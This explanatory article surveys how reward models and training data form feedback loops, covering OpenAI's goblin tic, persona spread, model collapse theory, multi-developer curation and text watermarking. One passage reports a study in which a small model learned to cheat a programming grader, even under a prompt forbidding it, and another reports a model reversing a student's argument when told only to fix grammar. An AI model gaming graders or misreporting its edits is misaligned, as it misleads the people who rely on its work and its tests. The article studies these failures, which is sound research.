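Developers who retrain a reward model usually use a fixed set of labelled pairs to judge whether the new one is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show how this can mislead in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdict in words. One kind names the better of two stories straight away, and the other reasons in writing first.

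The gold judge was a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit in which the story with more votes counted as better. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its labels. On a fixed test of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size than those that did not.

The order reversed when the judges trained policies to write stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered straight away produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap that size means the stronger player scores about 67% of the points. The 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons. Policies trained by a reasoning judge also fell further from their peak rating by the end of the run, by an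 average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

The same thing happened within the training of a single reasoning judge, which trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later, at 82.3%. Malik and colleagues similarly found that a high benchmark score did not make a reward model useful for their Tülu policy.

Several features of the study limit the conclusion. The gold judge, like the smaller direct judges, answers without reasoning first, so it may share their biases. Raychev and colleagues asked a different language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the policies trained with the direct judges in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their results. No judge changed while a policy was training, so the experiment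 tests the second step of the loop but not the fourth.

In one of the more successful runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. This repetition matters for retraining, but the gold rating did not reveal it.

### What the next reward can learn from

If a developer drew pairs at random from that policy's stories, both stories would have the shared opening line in about 88% of pairs, and exactly one would have it in about 11%. Even if an excellent judge labeled every pair, most of the labels would contain no information about the line, as in the toy example but to a lesser degree. To learn whether a habit should be rewarded, the reward model needs texts with the habit and texts without it, of otherwise similar quality. Older data can supply these because they include text from before the habit spread, which may partly explain why keeping all the data worked so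 well in both studies. A more direct method would be to edit the habit out of some texts and have them judged again.

The methods that learn rewards from web text differ in how much outside judgement they receive. A quality filter that takes its own highest-scoring pages as the next set of good examples, as in the variant that *Blu-WERP* tested, is at the greatest risk of adding to its errors, because it labels its own data and always picks the higher score. Readers' votes are outside labels as long as people cast them. When a fixed language model labels the pairs, its biases persist but don't change. If a developer replaces that model every year with a newer one, trained on a web that earlier rewards have influenced, the setup is closer to Zhu and colleagues' changing judge, though nobody has measured how much closer.

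In continuation pairs like those of Fan and colleagues, the label depends only on which text came next on the page, so an earlier reward model can't change how pairs are labeled. But the label doesn't measure quality either. If model-written pages contain a fluent error, the true continuation repeats it and still counts as chosen. Training on more of these pairs would keep the reward model up to date with text on the web, but wouldn't teach it which new patterns in that text are bad.

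Checking whether a judge is still reliable takes comparatively few outside labels. Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from small samples of a policy's current answers. With only 32 outside labels, the estimates averaged 90.5% for a healthy model (true value 91.1%) and 73.3% for a damaged one (true value 74.4%), with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. A developer could run this check on the policy's current answers before every retraining, and stop using the reward's own labels when fidelity starts to fall.

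## How does a chance habit of wording become permanent?

A reward can teach a policy wording that nobody wanted. Removing the reward should end the habit, unless the wording has already spread to something else that models learn from, such as stored training examples, the language models on which developers build new rewards, or people's own writing. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which outlasted the feature that apparently started it.

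### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for both. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

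A bigger rise in mentions of goblins came with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", included instructions to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful could explain part of this difference.

OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. For each task, its staff compared answers written during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. This comparison doesn't show whether the word itself or the playful passage around it raised the score, but training would make both more common either way.

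The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate had doubled from 10% to 20% in Nerdy answers, it would also have roughly doubled in ordinary ones, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.2%.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

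| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | Known from the design of the reward |
| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | Measured, in the comparison of rewards |
| The tic becomes more common in the model's training answers | Measured, with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| Developers reuse such answers as examples for the model to imitate | Partly measured: GPT-5.5's examples contained many goblins and gremlins, but OpenAI gives no count and does not trace each one to a rewarded answer |
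| The model produces the tic even more readily | Inferred |

The habit's spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones is also an inference. Its parallel rise in both supports this, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding agent.

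The habit's persistence in GPT-5.5 has at least two possible causes. The model learned from examples that contained the words, and its training began early enough that the old reward may also have shaped it. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. Training one copy of a model with the creature examples and another without them would separate the two causes.

This loop ran inside the company, not through the web. It fed the rewarded text back to the policy as examples to imitate. OpenAI does not report fitting a new reward model to that text, but it warns that reusing such answers as preference data could reinforce a tic, which would complete the loop's fourth step.

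The word "goblin" was also unusually easy to remove because few answers need it. OpenAI's search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word search cannot find a habit of vagueness or a favourite sentence rhythm.

### Habits that spread beyond the prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) in every example. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Alibaba's Qwen3-4B later mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

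When the model learned the habit under a playful-mentor prompt, which is much closer to Nerdy, the habit instead stayed mostly within that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits generally spread less when the training prompt moved the model further from its default behaviour.

Earlier training may explain why this differs from OpenAI's account. When the researchers first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then again under another prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, and one that already mentions a few goblins in ordinary answers may be in a similar position.

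The goblin test used imitation, but Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that used a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

A penalty for changing the model's behaviour under its default prompt largely solved both problems. Mentions of goblins fell to 4.5% under other prompts while staying at 61.0% under the training prompt, and cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. The usual KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but it removed most of the improvement in programming.

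### Why imitation alone need not amplify a habit

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) shows when a model that learns from its own output stays close to the original human data. In the paper's setup, each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

Their simplest example is a set of photographs of women, two thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two jobs. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share labelled "nurse" in the combined set rises to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share at 67%.

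Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the share of a trait in the model's output stays within δ of its share in the training data, whatever that share is. They prove that the output then never differs from the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k) / m

The formula follows from a balance between the two sources. Suppose the training data end up with an excess b of some trait. The model adds up to δ, so its own examples have an excess of b + δ, while new human examples have none. The data stop changing when

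b = (b + δ) × k / (m + k)

This gives b = δk/m, and adding δ gives the limit. If a model writes four fifths of the new data and δ is one percentage point, the output can never be more than five points off.

They tested this with GPT-2, adding 1,000 human-written sentence endings and 4,000 model-written ones in each round. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When GPT-2 drew words at random from the likelier candidates, the average number of quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allows. The guarantee doesn't cover beam search because it is not faithful in the required sense.

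Always choosing the most likely option amplifies habits that are already common but tends to eliminate rare ones. If a model's settings square the odds of each choice, a label's share rises from 67% to 80%, while a phrase's share falls from 1% to 0.01%. This kind of imitation would probably have eliminated the mentions of goblins.

A reward, by contrast, can raise the odds of a phrase however rare the phrase is. Suppose it doubles them. A phrase in 1% of the training data then appears in 2% of the output, and a phrase in 41% appears in 59%. The second increase is the largest that doubling the odds can produce, so δ is about 17 points. If the model writes four fifths of the new data, the theorem limits the total change to 86 points, which rules out almost nothing.

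Collecting more data would not help either, because this δ comes from the reward, not from imperfect learning. In this way, a phrase can spread from 1% of texts, as in the earlier illustration, without the large head start that the lock-in theorem requires.

People, as well as reward models, can do the selecting, because they post the outputs they prefer. Taori and Hashimoto list this as a limitation, since they assume that every model-written example enters the data. If people prefer a phrase, the posted text is no longer a faithful sample, even if the model's own output is.

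### A loop with simulated users

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on their own answers while their mix of users changes. The prompts come from two groups, and one group's share shrinks each round, as if those users were leaving because the model served them badly. The researchers had no access to real user data, so in the main experiments that share follows a fixed schedule.

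| Task | Group that shrinks | Its share of the prompts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | Left-leaning articles | 40% to 22% | The model's text leaned further right |
| Choosing between answers | Creative writing | 20% to 0% | The preference for non-creative answers grew |
| Solving mathematics problems | Hard problems | 40% to 20% | The gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed |

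The last result is not good news. The gap narrowed while overall accuracy was falling.

Wang and colleagues compared retraining from the original base model in every round with continuing to train the latest model. On a balanced set of news articles, 55.9% of the continuations by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaned right at the start. After three rounds, the figure was 64.9% when each round started from the base model and 71.4% when training continued from the latest model.

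Controls trained on human-written articles on the same schedule reached 60.9% and 59.8%, so training on the model's own text added about 4 points in the first case and 12 in the second. Wolf and colleagues also found that starting afresh was safer in their experiments with changing reward models.

The departing users mattered less than the model's own text. In a set of Llama 2 runs, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when one group shrank, but it also rose to 70.6% when the prompts and the groups' shares stayed the same.

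To limit this bias, Wang and colleagues generate several answers to each prompt, score them for fluency and similarity to the original text, and select more examples from the shrinking group. On the news task, this worked better than the four alternatives they tried. One alternative, keeping all the old data, only slowed the increase in bias on that task, but it worked slightly better than their method on the task of choosing between answers. Their method is itself a form of curation, and the researchers warn that badly designed scoring rules could introduce new biases.

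A smaller experiment shows that preference training doesn't amplify every bias. The researchers ranked the model's answers only by fluency and trained it to prefer the more fluent ones. Over three rounds of continued training, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text became more fluent. The density-ratio formula would explain this if fluency was only weakly related to political leaning in this experiment.

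### How a new reward model inherits an old habit

When fluent or helpful answers also tend to share a bias, a reward model can learn to favor the bias along with the quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that reward models trained on a biased policy's outputs shared its bias, while independently trained ones did not. Selecting answers with the independent models still increased the bias, because the biased answers were also better.

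Training a new reward model on fresh preference data may not remove an old habit, because the reward model also inherits biases from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The two groups favour different values, and the differences trace back to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to words. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data.

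These preferences can include writing style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases towards the styles of particular language models and persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence.

Together these findings suggest that a habit of wording could slowly return after a developer thought it had removed it. Chatbots put the phrase on the web, a new base model learns it in pretraining, and a reward model built on that base starts with a slight preference for it. Neither study tracked a particular phrase through this process.

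### Words that feedback training favours

A habit of overusing an ordinary word is harder to trace than a habit of mentioning goblins. The best-known example is "delve", one of 21 overused words that Tom Juzek and Zina Ward examined in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They suspected that the people who rate answers during training slightly prefer texts with such words, but an exploratory test with 201 participants in India was inconclusive.

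In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One version had only pretraining, and the other had further training, including training on human preferences. The second version used "underscore" 29 times as often as the first. It also used "nuanced" 8,342% more often, but the first version used that word only about once in 2.3 million words.

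Participants then chose between two abstracts written from the same notes, one of which had many more of the words that the further-trained model favoured. The participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often recruit raters, and they chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry loss would turn that preference into a bonus of about 0.10. A policy trained with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would then multiply the odds of such abstracts by 2.6. Reaching a factor of 29 would take a penalty of about 0.03 or many rounds of selection. The bonus is also spread across many words, so each word's share is smaller.

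One result goes against the theory. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, or something other than human ratings may have made it common. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and concluded that preference training is a plausible but unestablished cause of such words. They also found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

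### From chatbots into human writing

People spread these words further when they ask a chatbot to help with their writing. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an analysis of excess vocabulary implies that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured how language models change a text when they revise it. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial language models and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

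All three models made larger changes than the students did and moved the essays' meaning in a similar direction, whereas the students' changes moved it in many directions. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

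Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 let it write much of the text. Their essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without a chatbot, and these writers felt the result sounded less like them. The rest of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the ones written without it. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who relies on it heavily.

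In these cases a language model still produced some of the words, but people may also pick up the vocabulary and use it unaided. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The analysis attributes the rise to ChatGPT by comparing it with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases used to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT.

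*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious. It finds that most AI-associated words have become moderately more common in unscripted speech, with a much less sharp rise than in writing. For some of these words, chatbots may have sped up an existing trend. The paper also notes that what people say today becomes training data for later models.

If people adopt a model's wording, new human text no longer works as reference data, because the loop has changed it too. The earlier illustration, in which a phrase settled at 1.5% of the model's output with a synthetic share of 25%, assumed that people's own usage stayed at 1%. If people instead close half the gap between their original usage and the model's, the phrase settles at 2.7%, and if they close four fifths of it, the phrase settles at 27%.

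These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how far people move towards a model's usage. If people do adopt that usage, even a perfectly accurate record of authorship would label what they write as human.

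## What changes when many models write and read the same web?

Even if a developer keeps the phrases its own chatbot often uses out of its training data, it can still pick up those of other companies' chatbots from the web. Its next reward model then learns partly from text that other companies' rewards shaped, and the developer can't inspect those rewards. The other companies are in the same position.

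### What models gain and lose by reading each other

Vu and colleagues tested a simple version of this exchange, with no reward and no curation. They fine-tuned two copies of the same language model. One copy had a private collection of science questions, and the other had a private collection of school mathematics problems. Both also trained on the same books. In each generation, both models completed prompts from the private collections. The researchers pooled these completions and trained both models on a mixture of them and the original data.

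The table shows how the loss on each task changed over 15 generations of Llama 3.2 1B. A lower loss means that the model gave the correct answers a higher probability.

| Training data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half original, half pooled | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
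| Pooled text only | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With the half-and-half mixture, each model got much better at the other's task and only slightly worse at its own. The pooled text carried over some of what the other model learned from its private data. Three models trained in the same way gave similar results.

The models also became more alike. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two models' answers were, with 1 as the maximum. With the half-and-half mixture, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. With original data only, it fell in both subjects. On continuations of the books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the mixture and to 0.59 without any exchange, so most of that increase came from training on the same books.

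This loss of variety matters because a reward model can't learn whether to reward a habit from answers that all have it, as with the stories that shared an opening line. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) starts from the more hopeful idea that dissimilar models trained on their collective output can correct each other's errors. That could work for errors that only some models make, but it offers less protection against biases the models share, such as a preference for model-written text.

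### When selecting better outputs makes a model worse

*When and How Human Curation Backfires*, published in May 2026, adds curation to the exchange. Two models each train on real data, unselected model output, and model output that people have selected. A fixed share of the model output comes from the other model.

The paper proves that if both models train on enough real data, there is exactly one stable pair of models, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. It also gives a condition based on εL/γ, a quantity from performative prediction that must be below 1 for a single model. Under this condition, when two models have equal values, each value must be below ½ if the models always retrain at the same time, and below ¼ if they may retrain in any order. Competing companies retrain on their own schedules, so the ¼ limit is the relevant one.

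Settling doesn't guarantee a good result. More curation raises the reward of a model that trains alone, but with two models it can lower the reward of either one.

Suppose companies A and B measure the clarity and detail of their models' writing, with all scores starting at zero. Company A's users care only about clarity, but the clear answers they select also tend to leave out a lot of detail. A's model learns from these selections and from B's text, so it scores 1 point above B's model on clarity and 2 points below it on detail. B's model learns from A's text, and its clarity and detail scores each equal 0.4 times the sum of A's two scores, perhaps because explanations that skip steps are hard to learn from.

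| Round | A's clarity | A's detail | B's clarity and detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −2.40 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −2.72 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −2.98 | −1.18 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −3.18 | −1.34 |
| Eventually | −1.00 | −4.00 | −2.00 |

After one round, the curation seems to work. By the fifth, A's model writes less clearly than it did at the start, even though its users chose the clearer answers every time. The missing detail made B's text worse, and A's model then learned from that text. The total effect on A's clarity is 1 − 0.4 − 0.32 − 0.256 − ... = −1, where 1 is the direct effect and each later term is feedback that has passed through B one more time.

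These numbers are adapted from an example in the paper. The paper's own values also reverse the effect of curation, but repeated retraining with those values would produce wider and wider swings and never reach the stable point.

Reference data weaken the echoes. If half of B's training text came from people and stayed at the starting level, the first echo would be −0.2, each later one would be 0.4 times the one before, and A's clarity would settle at +0.67. But Company A doesn't decide how much human text B uses.

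### Warm pictures, cool pictures

The paper's main experiment used two image generators, one with a reward that favoured warm colours (strong reds, oranges and yellows) and the other with a reward that favoured strong blues. In each round, half of each generator's training pictures were real photographs from CIFAR-10 and half were curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm generator's usual 8,000 training pictures, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. They repeated this in six settings that varied how many of the curated pictures came from the other generator, and compared the results after 54 rounds.

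The extra 2,000 curated pictures raised the warm generator's reward when at most 30% of its curated pictures came from the cool generator, but lowered it in a setting with a larger share. When the cool generator took all its curated pictures from the warm one, its pictures drifted towards warm colours, and more curation for the warm generator worsened the drift. In the most strongly linked setting, the generators took 70% and 80% of their curated pictures from each other. Their colours swung back and forth before ending close to those of real photographs, and neither generator scored well.

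Many of the high-scoring pictures were blurs of nearly uniform colour, because filling a picture with one colour is the easiest way to score well on such a reward. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test. It shows that extra curation can backfire, but not how often this happens between commercial chatbots, whose developers want many of the same things.

In a simulation with 24 numerical traits, curating the first model's data pushed both models in a direction that, taken alone, improved their rewards, so the tastes involved were not simply opposed. More curation raised both models' rewards when the link between them was weak. When the link was strong, it still raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's.

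In an experiment with language models, one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised long news articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. But when the researchers gave each model the other's kind of input and scored it with its own reward, the scores rose. The exchange had changed both models in ways that their usual tests did not detect. A developer could likewise miss a habit its model picked up from other companies' text if its tests don't cover the kind of writing where the habit appears.

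All the rewards in these experiments were fixed, so none of them tests the loop's fourth step.

### Equilibrium among several learners

Performative prediction can describe this situation by letting each developer's data depend on everyone's models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of navigation apps, whose forecasts together determine how long a journey takes. The paper distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, every model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce, so retraining changes none of them. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could lower its loss by changing its own model, even counting the change's effect on its data. Ordinary retraining can at best find a performatively stable equilibrium.

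Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

√(x₁² + x₂² + ... + xₙ²) < 1

where xᵢ is the value of εL/γ for developer i, and ε measures how far that developer's data move when any of the models change. With equal values, each has to be below 0.71 for two developers and below 0.32 for ten. As Farina and Perdomo point out, the condition gets harder to meet as developers are added.

That may be too pessimistic for the web, where a new company's text also dilutes everyone else's. Suppose n companies write equal shares, use squared-error loss, and each see data that respond only to the average of all n models, with strength a. When the models' parameters together move a distance d, the average moves by at most d/√n. Each company's ε is therefore a/√n, and the n squares sum to a², so the condition is a < 1 for any number of companies.

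*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several learners that predict the same outcome. It proves that they can reach a stable and optimal state under suitable conditions, but can become unstable and even chaotic if they update too aggressively.

The result that Farina and Perdomo prove for no-regret methods also holds for any number of developers, whatever their influence. If each developer uses such a method on its own data, the round-by-round record of all their models forms a stable mixture. To use that mixture, however, the developers would all have to deploy their models from the same randomly chosen round, and competitors are unlikely to coordinate like that.

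### Manipulated choices

On an open web, some people who select a model's outputs may want to harm the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that recruits people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform, but reports no real case. In its experiments, an image generator made 50,000 pictures per round and trained on the 25,000 that a reward model selected. Genuine users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes from airplanes, their favourite, down to trucks.

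With honest choices, the generator produced more and more airplanes. The researchers then altered a fifth of the preference labels. When they picked those labels at random, the generator still made a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes, although results varied a lot between runs. When they picked the labels for maximum effect, the generator eventually made mostly pictures from the classes users liked least. Even one round of such changes lowered the average reward from 6.36 to between 5.47 and 5.65, depending on the method.

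Random errors do less damage than deliberate changes because they weaken preferences without reversing them. If users choose one picture over another 73% of the time, flipping a random fifth of the labels lowers the figure to 64%, which still favours the same picture. Deliberate changes can be concentrated where they do the most harm. In the paper's theory, the model keeps improving if the false reward tends to rise and fall with the true one, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if the two move in opposite directions.

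Adding real pictures pulled the generator back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but it did not restore what users wanted. Real pictures don't show which classes users prefer, so even many of them could only dilute the false choices. A developer would also need trustworthy judgements. Filtering out unusual choices instead is risky because it can remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

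### Who pays for clean data

Even at a Nash equilibrium, each developer counts only its own loss and ignores how its text affects other developers' data. Clean training data is therefore a common good that no developer has enough reason to protect.

Suppose ten companies write equal shares of the model-written text on the web, and each company's next reward model gives some useless habit a bonus of

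1 + 0.5 × (the average of the ten current bonuses)

The bonus settles at 2, compared with 1 without feedback. If one company labels its text so that all ten can replace it with text the loop has not affected, the bonus settles at 1.82 for everyone. That company does all the work of labeling and receives a tenth of the benefit. If all ten labeled their text, the bonus would fall to 1.

The incentive is even weaker when the loop is strong. With 1.5 in place of 0.5, the bonus grows without limit. Stopping that growth would take labels from four companies, because labels from three would only slow it.

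A company could instead keep a private record of its chatbot's output and remove matching pages from its own corpus. In the first version of the example, its bonus would settle at 1.90 and everyone else's at 1.99. The company would get more than half the benefit it would get from public labels, without marking its product, but everyone else would gain almost nothing.

Labelling may also drive away customers. One way to label text is with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that a watermark can reduce text quality, and that users can switch to a competitor that doesn't use one. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies therefore tend towards symbolic measures. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation even if outsiders can't check for it, while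 a system that outsiders can check costs more and may soon be obsolete.

Some of the resistance depends on what people use the labels for. If watermarks serve to catch people who pass off a chatbot's text as their own, those people have a reason to remove them or switch to another chatbot. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that interests would be better aligned if watermarks served the wider information ecosystem instead. Filtering training data seems to be such a use, since a developer can leave out a page without accusing its author of anything. Users would then have less reason to object, but the company that adds the watermark would still carry the burden for everyone else's benefit.

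## Which records of where text came from would break the loop?

A record of origin can weaken the loop by letting a developer leave model-written text out of the training data, which lowers the synthetic share η. It can also lower the sensitivity ε, so that a change in the reward moves the next dataset less. Finally, it can help a developer balance human and model authorship between the chosen and rejected texts, which removes the bonus for model-written text. Watermarks and detectors mostly help lower η, but for a reward model this balance matters at least as much.

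### Text from before the loop began

The simplest record is the date a crawler saved a page. A page in a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a developer can tell without a detector that a person almost certainly wrote it. The date has to come from the crawler because most pages carry no publication date, and a site can rewrite a page without changing the date at the top.

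Relying on old text is a serious problem for pretraining because a model needs to learn about recent events, laws and software. A reward model can be fitted to much less text. Fan and colleagues used about 7,200 chunks, so there is plenty of pre-2022 text for this. But that text contains no correct answers about 2026, so a reward model fitted only to it may score an outdated answer higher than a correct one.

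The chosen and rejected texts in each pair also have to have matching dates. If the chosen texts come from 2021 and the rejected ones from 2026, the reward model learns whatever distinguishes text from those years, and a policy trained on it will write as if it were still 2021.

A reward model trained on old pairs can still inherit habits from the language model it is built on, which may have been trained on web text from 2026. A dated corpus breaks the loop completely only if the developer also builds the reward model on an equally old language model, which would be weaker.

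### Keeping old data while adding new

A dated corpus has a fixed size, so its share of the training data shrinks as a developer adds newer text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by keeping all the data, including the original human data, and adding each generation's output to it. Many earlier experiments had discarded each generation's data.

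A proof for linear regression shows that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value when data accumulate. The batch from generation n is only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its random error adds 1/n² of the first value to the total, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6.

Later work qualified this result. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a bounded error can limit a model. In their analysis, if a fixed fraction of the data is synthetic, even a small one, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues considered developers who can train only on a fixed-size sample of the pile. The error then rises further than it does with the whole pile, but it still seems to level off.

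None of these results includes a reward, which pushes in the same direction every round. The phrase in the earlier example starts in 1% of texts, and its odds double with each selection. If each round's output replaces the last, 56% of texts contain the phrase after seven rounds. If each round instead adds an equal-sized batch of selected output to the existing data, the figure is 4.3% after seven rounds and 5.5% after ten, and it keeps rising. Keeping old data makes the next dataset less sensitive to the newest reward, which greatly slows the spread of a habit but doesn't stop it.

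### Text that people demonstrably wrote

Fresh human text would solve the staleness problem if somebody could show that people wrote it, for example by recording them as they produce it. For PixMo (2024), the collection from which Li and colleagues took their captions, Matt Deitke and colleagues asked people to describe pictures aloud for 60 to 90 seconds and kept the recordings as proof that nobody had copied a model's description.

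A language model then turned the transcripts into tidy captions, so the content has a verified human source, but a model chose some of the words. Because habits of wording can pass through the loop, a useful record would list separately who supplied the content and who chose the words.

An easier approach is to favour sites with less text from language models, such as those of universities and public bodies. This lowers η without new technology, but it also narrows the kinds of writing the reward model learns from. Neither approach keeps out phrases that people have picked up from chatbots and now use in their own writing.

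### How a watermark gets into text

A watermark lets a developer recognise text after people have copied it elsewhere. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, and that this family of methods goes back to a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022. Aaronson's version is the easiest to follow:

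1. A secret key and the last few words produce a number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate next word. Without the key, the numbers look random.
2. The program picks the word with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the probability that the language model gives the word. Over many contexts, each word still appears as often as its probability implies.
3. A detector with the same key recomputes the numbers for the words in a text. They average ½ in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

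For example, when two words are equally likely, the program picks the one with the larger random number, which averages ⅔. After about 48 such choices, the average for a typical watermarked text is four standard errors above ½. About one in 30,000 ordinary texts averages that high.

Editing quickly increases the amount of text a detector needs. Suppose each number depends on the four preceding words, and somebody replaces one word in five at random. A choice still counts only if its word and the four before it are unchanged, which happens 33% of the time. The detector then needs about nine times as many choices, or roughly 450.

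In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested an earlier kind of watermark on text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. Detecting it took 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested SynthID-Text against four kinds of attack, including paraphrase. Adding a signal tied to meaning raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed texts and false alarms, by 11.1%.

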